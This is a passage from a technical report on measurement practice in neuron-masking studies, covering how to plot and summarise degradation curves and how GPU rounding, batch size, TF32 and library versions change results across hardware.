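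Chen and colleagues call each weight a neuron, so a "top 10%" on their horizontal axis can't be compared with 10% of the neurons in a masking study. The horizontal axis should show the number of units masked and name the unit, with the total in the caption so that readers can calculate shares. A logarithmic axis is useful for long searches but can't show zero, so the plot needs a separate mark for the unmasked model.

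To save time, a laboratory can search in large steps and then mask neurons one at a time within the interval where the model failed. This finds the first failure only if the model didn't fail and recover inside an interval that the search skipped.

### Sudden jumps and smooth averages

Recovery does happen in a closely related experiment. For their attack on the signs of weights, Galil and colleagues published results for 48 image classifiers after each of the first ten sign flips. They measure accuracy reduction,

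$$\mathrm{AR}(k)=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_0-\mathrm{Acc}_k}{\mathrm{Acc}_0}$$

where Acc_k is the accuracy after k flips. In the version of the attack that uses gradients, EfficientNet-B4's accuracy reduction was 90.4% after three flips, 40.2% after four, 99.9% after seven, 9.2% after eight and 99.9% again after ten.

An extra flip can partly cancel an earlier one. In MobileNetV3-Large, a third flip in the same small filter as an earlier one lowered the reduction from 81.3% to 47.0%, while a third flip in a different filter raised it to 94.0%. Another possible explanation for the EfficientNet-B4 results is that the code drew a new random input for each number of flips, and so may have chosen different weights each time.

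The version without gradients gave these accuracy reductions for five of the networks, in percent, with their average:

| Flips | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNet-B3 | EfficientNet-B1 | ConvNeXt-Large | EfficientNet-B4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 32.9 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 99.8 | 49.5 | 11.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 32.3 |
| 3 | 99.8 | 47.7 | 35.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 37.0 |
| 4 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 48.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 50.3 |
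| 5 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 60.8 |
| 6 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 61.3 |
| 7 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 98.1 | 56.0 | 8.3 | 72.3 |
| 8 | 99.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 59.5 | 8.6 | 72.9 |
| 9 | 99.9 | 98.6 | 99.2 | 61.1 | 9.4 | 73.6 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 98.6 | 99.3 | 61.5 | 97.8 | 91.4 |

Each of the five networks has a jump of about 50 points or more in a single step. ConvNeXt-Large goes from 4.5% to 56.0% at the seventh flip, and EfficientNet-B4 goes from 9.4% to 97.8% at the tenth. The average never rises by more than about 20 points per step, so it looks like a fairly steady decline, which none of the networks went through.

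This happens because the runs jump at different values of k. If every run went straight from no damage to complete failure, the average damage at k would be the share of runs that had failed by that point. The slope of the average curve would depend only on how widely the collapse points were spread, so it could not show how suddenly any one model failed.

This weakens one of Qin and colleagues' arguments. They contrast the sudden collapse caused by their chosen neurons with the gradual decline caused by random ones, but the random curve is an average of ten trials, which may have smoothed out sudden jumps in some of them. The random neurons still did far less damage.

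Research on model training has the same problem. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes tasks on which models trained from different seeds either succeed or fail, with few results in between. As the models get larger, the most common result jumps while the average rises smoothly. The paper therefore plots the share of successful runs and their average accuracy separately.

Plotting an average with error bars can also make individual runs look less stable than they are. *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) shows five seeds as separate curves because each run is stable but different runs settle in different places.

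*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) studies grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to perform well on new data long after it has learned its training examples. It recommends reporting how often grokking occurs across many seeds and comparing conditions seed by seed. In a masking experiment, this means testing two models or settings with the same set of seeds and comparing the two runs for each seed.

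### One number for a whole curve

The collapse point k* leaves out the damage before and after the threshold. Some researchers instead average the damage over the whole curve. Galil and colleagues use mean accuracy reduction, the average of AR(1) to AR(N), usually with N = 10.

This measure can rank models differently from their final accuracy loss. ConvNeXt-Base appears slightly more vulnerable than EfficientNet-B4, with a mean reduction of 15.5% against 13.4%. After ten flips, however, ConvNeXt-Base has lost 28.4% of its accuracy and EfficientNet-B4 has lost 97.8%. Stopping at nine flips would have lowered EfficientNet-B4's mean reduction to 4.0%.

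Area measures are similar but differ in detail. The area over the perturbation curve, which comes from research on explaining a model's decisions, is the average fall in the model's score as researchers remove parts of an input in order of supposed importance. The definition in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) includes the unmodified input as step zero, so it divides the total fall by one more than the number of removal steps.

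The trapezoidal rule in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) joins neighboring points with straight lines and divides the area underneath by the range tested. For a curve with values c_j at k_j units masked, starting from k_0 = 0 and ending at k_M, this gives

$$\frac{1}{k_M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(k_j-k_{j-1})\,\frac{c_j+c_{j-1}}{2}$$

For EfficientNet-B4's accuracy reductions, the three methods give 13.4%, 12.2% and 8.5%. The trapezoidal rule works best when steps are uneven. In tests at 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 neurons, a simple average weights every point equally, while the trapezoidal rule gives 90% of the weight to the interval between 100 and 1,000.

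Area scores are also hard to compare between models. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) found that the highest and lowest possible scores differ between models, and that correcting for this substantially changed the ranking of models but changed the ranking of explanation methods much less. In masking studies, area scores are therefore probably safer for comparing neuron rankings within one model than for comparing models.

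### What to plot and tabulate

The main plot should have one thin line for each run, with a marker at every number of masked neurons (k) tested. For perplexity, the vertical axis should show either the average negative log-probability or perplexity on a logarithmic scale. A second plot can show the share of runs that have collapsed by each k. If a study also plots a summary line, it should show the median and keep the individual runs visible.

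The results file needs a row for every run and every k:

| Column | Contents |
|---|---|
| Run | Model, ranking and seed, or random set |
| k | Number of units masked, including zero |
| Average negative log-probability | One column for each evaluation text |
| Other scores | Accuracy or CLIP score, with its scale and scoring rule |
| Undefined outputs | Number of empty or unscorable answers |

From this file, anyone can apply a different rule without running the model again. The following function returns the interval that contains the collapse point:

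```python
import math

def collapse_interval(ks, nll, previous_step=False, rise=1.0):
    # ks[0] is 0; nll is the average negative log-probability
    if not all(math.isfinite(v) for v in nll):
        raise ValueError("decide how to treat undefined scores")
    for i in range(1, len(ks)):
        reference = nll[i - 1] if previous_step else nll[0]
        if (nll[i] - reference) / math.log(10) >= rise:
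            return ks[i - 1], ks[i]
    return None    # no collapse in the range tested
```

For the worked example, it returns (2, 3) with the baseline rule and nothing with the previous-step rule. A summary table should give this interval for tenfold, hundredfold and thousandfold rises and note any later recovery.

A run that never collapses belongs in the table as "over 1,000", if 1,000 was the last number tested. Leaving such runs out or recording them as exactly 1,000 makes the models look more fragile. The median collapse point can still be calculated if more than half of the runs collapsed, but the average can't.

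## Why the same code gives different numbers on different hardware

Two laboratories can agree on every choice described so far, run the same code and still get different numbers. A computer rounds the result of almost every calculation, and the rounding in a long sum depends on the order in which the numbers are added, which often differs between GPUs.

### Rounding

Computers store most numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. The exponent sets the scale, and a fixed number of fraction bits hold the digits:

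| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Gap between neighboring values from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 |

The gaps between the values the format can store are twice as wide from 2 to 4 as from 1 to 2, four times as wide from 4 to 8, and so on. When the exact result of an addition falls in a gap, the processor normally rounds it to the nearest value the format can store.

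Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two orders. BF16 has no values between 1 and 1.0078125, so any result below the halfway point, about 1.0039, becomes 1:

| Order in BF16 | After the first addition | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1.0 | 0.0043 | 1.0043, stored as 1.0078125 |
| (0.0016 + 1.0) + 0.0027 | 1.0016, stored as 1 | 1.0027, stored as 1 |

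In FP32, both orders give 1.0043 to seven decimal places, but FP32 only makes rounding differences smaller and doesn't remove them. Adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in that order gives 0.2, while adding 0.1 and 0.2 before subtracting 0.1 gives the next larger number the format can represent. The gap between the two results is about 0.001 in BF16 and 0.000000015 in FP32.

Two GPUs can also give different results for the same calculation. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, filled a 100 × 100 matrix with the value 0.01 and summed the squares of its entries. The exact answer is 1, but an Nvidia A100 gave 0.99999994 and an H100 gave 0.99999905. FP32 values just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so the A100's result was one step from the exact answer and the H100's was sixteen.

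Massive activations make one term in some of a language model's sums far larger than the rest. Take the vector used earlier to explain RMS normalization, with one entry of 2,622 and 4,095 entries of 0.2. Normalization adds up the squares, which are 6,874,884 and 4,095 copies of 0.04. FP32 values near 6,874,884 are 0.5 apart, so adding 0.04 to the large square rounds back to the same number. If a processor starts with the large square and adds the others one at a time, all 4,095 small squares are lost. If it adds the small squares first, they total about 164, which is large enough to change the final sum. The divisor differs by only about 0.001% between the two orders. Real GPUs add in blocks, so they lose less.

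### What changes the order of addition

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many products, often thousands. A GPU divides the sum into blocks, works on many blocks at once and then combines their totals. Nvidia's matrix library, cuBLAS, contains many routines, called kernels, that do this with different block sizes. It selects one based on the GPU, number format and matrix shapes. Möller and colleagues attribute the difference between their A100 and H100 results to this selection.

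The chip fixes part of the order of addition. Recent Nvidia GPUs multiply matrices in circuits called tensor cores, and software can't change how these group their additions. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that on an A100 in BF16, each step adds eight products to a running total. Other GPU generations group the products differently. GPUs also use built-in approximations for exponentials, reciprocals and square roots, so attention and normalization can give different results even when the order of addition is the same.

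Two cards of the same model normally give identical results. Cankaya found this with A100s rented from two cloud companies. However, cloud companies can divide one card between customers. Möller and colleagues found that a full A100 and a 40-gigabyte partition of one gave identical results for the image model ResNet-18 but could give different results for two other models.

The batch size, the number of texts that the GPU processes together, also affects the choice of routine. With a small batch, many of the GPU's cores would otherwise be idle, so the library may split each sum between several cores and then combine the parts. In an extreme example, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) multiplies one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differ by up to 1,669. The inputs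 run from −1,000 to 1,000, so the running totals can reach about a billion before they mostly cancel, and FP32 values of that size are 64 apart.

The effect is common in ordinary matrix routines. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compared the first row of a cuBLAS result at 12 batch sizes from 1 to 64. The row differed from the batch-of-one result at 11 of the 12 sizes, on all three GPU models and for every matrix shape. The remaining size was presumably the batch of one.

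Cankaya found that only the batch size mattered, not the content of the other texts in the batch. When the model processed whole prompts, the effect disappeared above about 4,000 tokens. Qin and colleagues ranked neurons with a 30-token passage, well below that threshold, so their scores could change slightly depending on whether the 100 noisy copies were run one at a time or all together. Some evaluation programs choose the largest batch that fits in memory, so moving to a GPU with more memory can change the batch size as well as the processor.

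When GPUs share a single matrix calculation, the number of GPUs can change the result because the software has to add up their partial sums. Two partial sums give the same total in either order, but the total of four can depend on which two are added first. Even with two GPUs, the total can differ from a single GPU's because a single GPU groups the additions differently.

Placing whole layers on different GPUs avoids this problem. Cankaya ran Mistral Small 3 this way on one, two and four A100s and got identical results. This is further reason to doubt that automatic splitting caused the varying outputs that Chouldechova and colleagues saw.

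Software updates can replace routines or change how the library selects them. Cankaya compared results from A100s running four versions of CUDA. Between versions 11.8 and 12.1, the values passed from layer to layer in Qwen2.5-7B differed by 1% to 5%. Between 12.8 and 12.9, the values were identical in all 29 layers sampled. The CUDA version can therefore matter more than the batch size. In Cankaya's rough ordering, the number format had the largest effect, followed by the attention routine, the GPU model and then factors such as batch size.

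### Additions in no fixed order

The causes above give repeatable results if nothing changes, but atomic additions do not. They let many cores add to one shared total as soon as each is ready, so the order of the additions depends on which core finishes first. That order can change from run to run with memory traffic or temperature.

Yuan and colleagues say that the order of addition in GPU calculations depends on how the GPU schedules threads, the small units of work it runs in parallel. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this explanation for language models. It notes that multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on one GPU gives identical bits every time, and that a model's forward pass (the calculation from input to prediction) usually contains no atomic additions.

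Cankaya's tests mostly support Thinking Machines Lab's account. Repeated runs of models from several families gave identical results, without any special settings, as long as the GPU model, software, number format and batch stayed the same. The exceptions were certain quantized models. Qwen3-8B, compressed with GPTQ, gave probabilities that varied between runs when the routine for unpacking its weights used atomic additions, but constant ones with another routine.

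Some gradient routines also use atomic additions, so a gradient-based ranking like the one for InstructBLIP can vary between runs even when the masking stage doesn't.

### TF32 and other reduced-precision modes

Some settings change the rounding itself. TF32, a mode on Nvidia GPUs from the A100 onward, speeds up FP32 matrix calculations by cutting the inputs to 10 fraction bits, the same as FP16, while keeping FP32's 8 exponent bits. The program's variables are still labeled FP32, so a researcher can report FP32 without knowing that part of the calculation was less precise.

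In the example from Möller and colleagues, the nearest TF32 value to 0.01 is about 0.010002. Squaring it and adding 10,000 copies of the result gives about 1.0004, an error roughly 450 times the H100's. Changing the order of addition would barely reduce this error, because every input has the same rounding error.

By default, PyTorch enables TF32 for convolutions, which slide a small filter across an image, but not for matrix multiplication. The image encoders in LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP both begin with a convolution. Unless Lu and colleagues changed the default, their FP32 experiments on an H100 probably used TF32 for that step. An older GPU without TF32 would have used full FP32.

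By default, PyTorch also allows some FP16 and BF16 matrix routines to combine partial sums in 16 bits instead of 32, so the same code can round differently when the library selects a different routine.

### Two kinds of variation

Run-to-run variation occurs when the same code gives different results on the same machine. Cross-hardware variation occurs between different processors or different numbers of processors. Deterministic settings in PyTorch address only the first. A typical set looks like this:

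```python
import os
os.environ["CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG"] = ":4096:8"

import torch
torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)
torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False

# These lines change precision, not repeatability
torch.backends.cuda.matmul.allow_tf32 = False
torch.backends.cudnn.allow_tf32 = False
```

The first setting gives cuBLAS a fixed working memory, which it needs for repeatable results in some situations. The second makes PyTorch use repeatable routines and stop with an error if an operation has none. The third stops PyTorch from timing several convolution routines and picking the fastest, which can differ between runs. These settings can slow a program down, but the forward pass of a language model rarely needs the slower routines.

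With these settings, an A100 and an H100 can each repeat their own results, but their results can still differ because each GPU follows a different fixed order. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) also distinguishes between one implementation whose results vary and two repeatable implementations whose results differ.

| What changes | Where it appears | What removes the difference |
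|---|---|---|
| Order of atomic additions | Repeated runs on one machine | Deterministic settings or another routine |
| Batch size or text length | Different batches on one machine | Fixed batch shapes or batch-invariant routines |
| Number of GPUs sharing a matrix | Different set-ups | The same number, or routines with one order for any number |
| Library version | Different installations | The same versions |
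| GPU model | Different machines | The same GPU model, or software that imitates it |
| TF32 | GPUs with and without it, or different settings | Turning it off |

Differences across hardware aren't random, so software can reproduce them. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on a CPU and reproduces the arithmetic of the A100, H100, L40 and L40S, including their rounding. It matched all 71 million values exactly in a test on an attention block of Qwen3-4B with 4,000 tokens. A laboratory without an H100 could use such a program to check a disputed result, but it would be much too slow to compute a full degradation curve.

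Another approach is to use arithmetic whose results vary less across hardware. Integer sums are exact in any order, as long as they fit in the available bits. Quantized models use integers but then multiply by a scale, which brings back rounding. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* proposes scales that are powers of two, because multiplying by a power of two normally changes only the exponent. Quantization changes the model, however, so an attack study's results would no longer describe the original weights.

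### Batch invariance and its cost

A routine is batch-invariant if a text's result doesn't depend on how many other texts are in the batch. This matters most on servers, which group requests from different users into batches of varying size.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The lab used greedy decoding, which should give the same answer every time, but got 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the lab used batch-invariant routines for normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, all 1,000 answers were the same.

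These routines use one order of addition for every batch size, even when another would be faster. Later systems have reduced the cost, but the measurements vary widely:

| System | Test | Cost of batch invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's version of vLLM | 1,000 answers from Qwen3-8B | 26 seconds rose to 42 |
| SGLang, September 2025 | 256 requests to Qwen3-8B | 24% to 55% more time |
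| SGLang, tested by Gond and colleagues | 11 requests at once | 56% fewer tokens per second |

vLLM and SGLang are widely used programs for running language models. The SGLang figures for September 2025 come from LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). The average slowdown was 34% with the two faster attention routines. In 50 trials, the normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, and the deterministic mode always gave one.

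*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found a larger slowdown when only one of the 11 requests needed repeatable output, because SGLang ran the whole batch through the slower routines. It also measured Thinking Machines Lab's matrix routine at 63% below the speed of cuBLAS, whereas the lab had reported a loss of about 20%. The slowdown evidently depends on the GPU and the shape of the matrices.

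Newer work suggests that the slowdown from batch invariance can be much smaller. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant routines, written for that model, with minimal overhead. *Detent* (2026) instead controls the information that the software uses to select routines, so that the batch can't affect the choice. According to its title, it does this at nearly normal speed.

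Both widely used programs now have built-in modes, but their limits affect comparisons between machines. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its mode as beta. The mode supports Nvidia GPUs from the A100 generation onward and some AMD and Intel processors, whereas an earlier version of the documentation required an H100 or newer. The tested models include Qwen2.5 up to 32B and several Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models, but not Qwen2.5-72B, LLaVA or InstructBLIP. The mode may be slower, but the documentation doesn't give a figure.

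SGLang's deterministic mode uses one attention routine by default on H100s and older GPUs and another on the newer Blackwell generation, according to *Deterministic Inference*. Two laboratories can therefore turn on the same option and still run different calculations. Specifying the same routine by name removes that difference if both GPUs support the routine, but it doesn't remove the differences between the chips.

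The guarantee is also limited when several GPUs share a model. In September 2025, LMSYS reported repeatable results for one or two GPUs, but larger groups still needed changes to the software. vLLM now fixes the order in which GPUs combine their sums, except for some unusual vector sizes. Neither guarantees that two GPUs will give the same bits as four. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) provides routines that do, by using the same tree of additions within and between GPUs.

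Most neuron experiments can use a less demanding method, because the researcher controls the batches. Gond and colleagues note that most GPU routines use the same order of operations for all inputs of a given shape, and that a text's position in the batch usually makes no difference. The researcher therefore only needs to keep the number of texts per batch and their padded length the same every time. A laboratory that scores 1,000 texts in batches of 32 has only 8 texts in the last batch, so it should add 24 filler texts and discard their scores.

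Batch-invariant modes are more useful for benchmarks with long generated answers, where the batch shrinks as answers finish. But masking is awkward in vLLM because, as Cankaya points out, hooks on its internal model can break between versions and don't work with some of its speed optimizations. A researcher can avoid hooks by deleting the matching rows or columns from the stored weights, as in the hook test above, and loading the edited model into vLLM.

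### LayerCast

Higher precision reduces every difference that comes from the order of addition. FP32 has 16 more fraction bits than BF16, so its rounding steps are 65,536 times smaller. However, Yuan and colleagues estimate that running a model in FP32 takes twice the memory and time of BF16. A 72B model's weights alone would take 288 gigabytes instead of 144.

Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 but calculates in FP32, converting each layer's weights just before each matrix multiplication. This conversion is exact, so a model published in BF16 loses no precision, though storing an FP16 model in BF16 would lose up to three fraction bits per weight. In their tests, LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers changed with the batch size or number of GPUs.

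All the reported LayerCast tests used A100s, so they don't show how well it works across GPU models. Yuan and colleagues did test ordinary FP32 on both A100s and L40Ss, and accuracy varied far less than in BF16. LayerCast also computes in FP32, so it should give a similar benefit, provided TF32 is off. With TF32 on, its matrix multiplications would have only 10 fraction bits and much of the benefit would disappear.

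Neither method gives identical bits. The A100 and H100 sums at the start of this section were both in FP32.

### Where in a model the differences arise

Möller and colleagues tested where cross-hardware differences enter a model. They ran an image classifier on one GPU up to a chosen layer, copied that layer's output to a second GPU and finished the calculation there, repeating this for each layer. They measured layer i's contribution as |δ_i − δ_{i−1}|, where δ_i is the gap between the scores of two competing classes when the first i layers ran on the first GPU.

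In ResNet and EfficientNet, which are built mostly from convolutions, small differences accumulated across many layers, and the gap moved up and down like a random walk. In ViT, an image transformer, most of the change between an A100 and an H100 came from the first layer, its only convolution.

The ViT result is uncertain because another passage in the same paper reports no measurable difference between the H100 and the A100 in the first layer. TF32 could cause a large first-layer difference for the Quadro RTX 6000, the only one of the paper's five GPU models without it, but it wouldn't explain a difference between an A100 and an H100, since both support it.

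Möller and colleagues had also altered these models so that tiny rounding differences would change the predicted class. Their measurements therefore show where differences can enter, but not how often they would change an ordinary model's output.

The same method would work for a neuron ranking. If two laboratories get different lists from the same saved noise, one laboratory can load the other's values at each layer in turn and rank the neurons in the layers after it. The lists should agree once the copied values come from after the layer that caused the difference. If the lists still disagree about a neuron when the layer just before it has identical values, the cause is in that neuron's own layer or in the scoring code.

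## How far hardware differences can move a degradation curve

No published study seems to measure the same neuron-masking curve on several types of processor. Qin and colleagues used only A800s, and Lu and colleagues used only an H100. Anyone who wants to know the size of the effect has to estimate it from related experiments.

Rounding differences can affect the degradation curve by changing the perplexity measured with a given set of neurons masked, the ranking of the neurons, the text that a masked model generates, or the outcome of a training process that chooses what to change in the model. The effect on perplexity is probably tiny, but the effect on the outcome of training can be large.

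### Masking the same neurons

Qin and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they masked the same neurons in three number formats and measured perplexity on 1,000 samples from WikiText-103:

| Model | Neurons masked | Unmasked, FP16 | Unmasked, FP32 | Unmasked, FP64 | Masked, all three formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 3 | 18.1606 | 18.1637 | 18.1632 | 1,730,000 |
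| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 17.9204 | 17.9218 | 17.9213 | 1,590,000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 4 | 13.4696 | 13.4691 | 13.4687 | 387,000 |

Changing the number format moved the unmasked perplexities by less than 0.02%. The masked perplexities agree to the three digits given, so they could still differ by up to about half a percent. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also gave the same answers to five factual questions in FP16 and FP32, and the same repeated nonsense in both after masking.

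These results give a rough idea of how much changing the GPU would affect perplexity. FP64 is nearly exact, so the gap between the FP16 and FP64 columns shows how far rounding moves the perplexity on one GPU. A second GPU working in FP16 would make errors of about the same size, so their perplexities should differ by a few hundredths of a percent at most. BF16, which Qin and colleagues didn't test, has rounding steps eight times larger, which suggests a difference of around 0.1%, still far below a 5% tolerance. But these estimates come from three small models, and errors could build up further in a 70B model, which has many more layers.

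The FP32 and FP64 columns differ by 0.0004 to 0.0005, which is between a fifth and just over half of the gap between FP16 and FP64. They should be practically identical, because FP32's rounding steps are 8,192 times smaller than FP16's. TF32, which the A800 supports, would explain the difference.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* compares seven single matrix products, computed with LayerCast, on an A100, an L40S and an H100. None of the seven gave identical bits on all three GPUs. Where two GPUs disagreed, between 88% and 99% of the output values differed, but by no more than five millionths of the output's scale. Moving an experiment to another GPU can therefore change nearly every number, though each only very slightly.

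In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) report the closest measurements of token probabilities in whole language models. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion weights in BF16 on Nvidia's A100, RTX A6000 and H200 and on Huawei's Ascend 910. In each test, they ran one question in a batch with 1 to 15 others, and repeated this 50 times. They then compared the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step, stopping where the answers began to differ.

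About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was almost the same size on all four processors and across versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion weights. Fu and colleagues measured the variation within each processor's results, so this similarity doesn't show that the processors agreed with one another. Two processors could vary equally around different averages.

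Nearly all the variation was in tokens with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8. The reason is the way a model turns its raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. If rounding changes one token's logit by a small amount δ, its probability p changes by about

$$\Delta p\approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

which is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero at either end. But perplexity uses the logarithm of the probability, and this changes by about

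$$\Delta\log p\approx(1-p)\,\delta$$

For δ = 0.1, the two formulas give:

| Probability of the token | Change in probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.099 |

An unlikely token's probability barely changes, but its contribution to perplexity changes by nearly the full 0.1. A badly damaged model gives most correct tokens very low probabilities, so its perplexity should be somewhat more sensitive to rounding than an intact model's.

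Averaging over many tokens removes most of the effect of rounding differences between hardware. If each token's log-probability shifted independently by about 0.1, the average over a 30-token passage would shift by about 0.1/√30 = 0.018, and perplexity would change by 1.8%. Over 100,000 tokens, perplexity would change by about 0.03%. A tenfold rise in perplexity corresponds to a drop of 2.303 in average log-probability, so on a steep curve rounding would matter only if a model landed almost exactly on the threshold.

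The same 1.8% change matters more on a shallow curve. If each extra neuron raised perplexity by only 0.1%, it would move the collapse point by 18 neurons. Such shifts are more likely with the short passage that Qin and colleagues use to decide when a model has collapsed than with a long text.

### A different order of neurons

All the evidence so far is for a fixed list of neurons. If a laboratory ranks the neurons again on its own GPU, rounding can also change the list, and even a tiny rounding difference can then have a large effect.

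As the example of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct showed earlier, a swap between the fourth and fifth neurons moves the collapse point from four to five. The table adds a swap between the third and fourth. It assumes that Qin and colleagues numbered the neurons in ranked order and that the fifth neuron on the list is harmless:

| Neurons masked | Published order | Third and fourth swapped | Fourth and fifth swapped |
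|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| 2 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 24.9 | 23.8 | 24.9 |
| 4 | 1,590,000 | 1,590,000 | about 25 |
| 5 | about 1,590,000 | about 1,590,000 | about 1,590,000 |
| Collapse point | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Swapping the third and fourth neurons changes only one perplexity value, by 4%. A model like this collapses only when all four neurons are masked, so its collapse point is the position of the last of the four on the list. If rounding pushed one of them down to 50th place, the collapse point would be 50.

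Whether rounding can move the curve depends on the gap between the neurons' scores. Qin and colleagues' method averages the differences between 100 noisy runs and a single run on the original passage. Rounding errors in the noisy runs mostly cancel out in the average, but an error in the original run doesn't, because it affects all 100 differences.

Suppose two neurons have scores of 52 and 50, and nearly all of each score comes from the neuron's value on the original passage. If changing the GPU shifted each value at random by about 1%, the neurons would have about a 0.3% chance of swapping ranks. If the shifts were about 5%, the chance would be 29%. Cankaya measured differences of 1% to 5% in a model's internal values between two versions of CUDA, so shifts of this size are realistic, although nobody has measured them for a neuron ranking. Running the original passage in true FP32 would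 make the shifts far smaller and, with only 30 tokens, would add very little computation.

Lu and colleagues' score averages over 300 images and has no shared run of this kind, so independent rounding errors of 5% per image would shrink to about 0.3% in the average.

Since the top of a ranked list is probably stable, the collapse points most at risk are those that depend on neurons further down. In Qin and colleagues' main results, four of the 21 models had a rise in perplexity of less than a hundredfold at collapse, and all four needed a relatively large number of neurons:

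| Model | Neurons masked at collapse | Rise in perplexity on WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 14-fold |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23 | 21-fold |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 11 | 32-fold |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 86-fold |

The other 17 models collapsed after 3 to 13 neurons, with rises of at least 160-fold. If a second laboratory repeated the whole study on different GPUs, the collapse points of the remaining four models would be the most likely to change, because their longer lists give more chances for a swap and their margins over the threshold are smaller. A different collapse point for one of those four would be weak evidence against the original study, but a collapse point of 30 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which originally needed three neurons, would suggest a difference in method.

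### Scores based on generated text

Perplexity on a fixed text averages out small changes, but text generation can magnify them. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can determine which one the model picks, and everything after it can be different. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model running in BF16 gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the two answers diverged.

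They tested four models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, one for each combination of GPU type (A100 or L40S), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy over the 12 set-ups, in percentage points. AIME'24 has 30 problems from a US mathematics competition, and MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems.

| Model | BF16: AIME'24 | BF16: MATH500 | FP16: AIME'24 | FP16: MATH500 | FP32: AIME'24 | FP32: MATH500 |
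|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

Much of the 9.15 figure comes from the small size of the test. With 30 questions, one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is fewer than three questions. On MATH500, one changed answer moves the score by 0.2 points, so a standard deviation of 1.04 is about five questions.

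If every answer were an independent coin flip, the standard deviation would be 50/√n points for a test with n questions. That is 9.1 for AIME'24 and 2.2 for MATH500, so the number of questions alone accounts for a factor of about four. The measured standard deviations for the first model differ by a factor of nearly nine. Its answers to the AIME problems must therefore also have been less stable, probably because they were longer. The length of its AIME answers varied by about 9,200 tokens between set-ups, compared with about 2,800 for MATH500.

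A standard deviation from only 12 set-ups is uncertain by about a fifth. That uncertainty may explain why DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B appears less stable in FP16 than in BF16 on AIME'24, even though FP16 rounds more finely. The 12 set-ups also differ in three factors, so 9.15 points isn't the effect of changing the GPU model alone.

To separate the causes, Yuan and colleagues measured how much the probability of the chosen token varied before the answers diverged. It varied more with four GPUs than with two, and slightly more on A100s than on L40Ss. It also varied more with smaller batches, whereas Fu and colleagues found that variation grew with batch size on every processor. The tests differed, however. Yuan and colleagues compared different numbers of GPUs at each batch size, while Fu and colleagues compared repeated runs on a single processor. The effect of batch size probably depends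 on which routines the software selects, so neither result gives a general rule.

FP32 removes most of the divergence. On MATH500, more than 90% of the first model's answers diverged at some point in BF16, but only 2.2% did in FP32.

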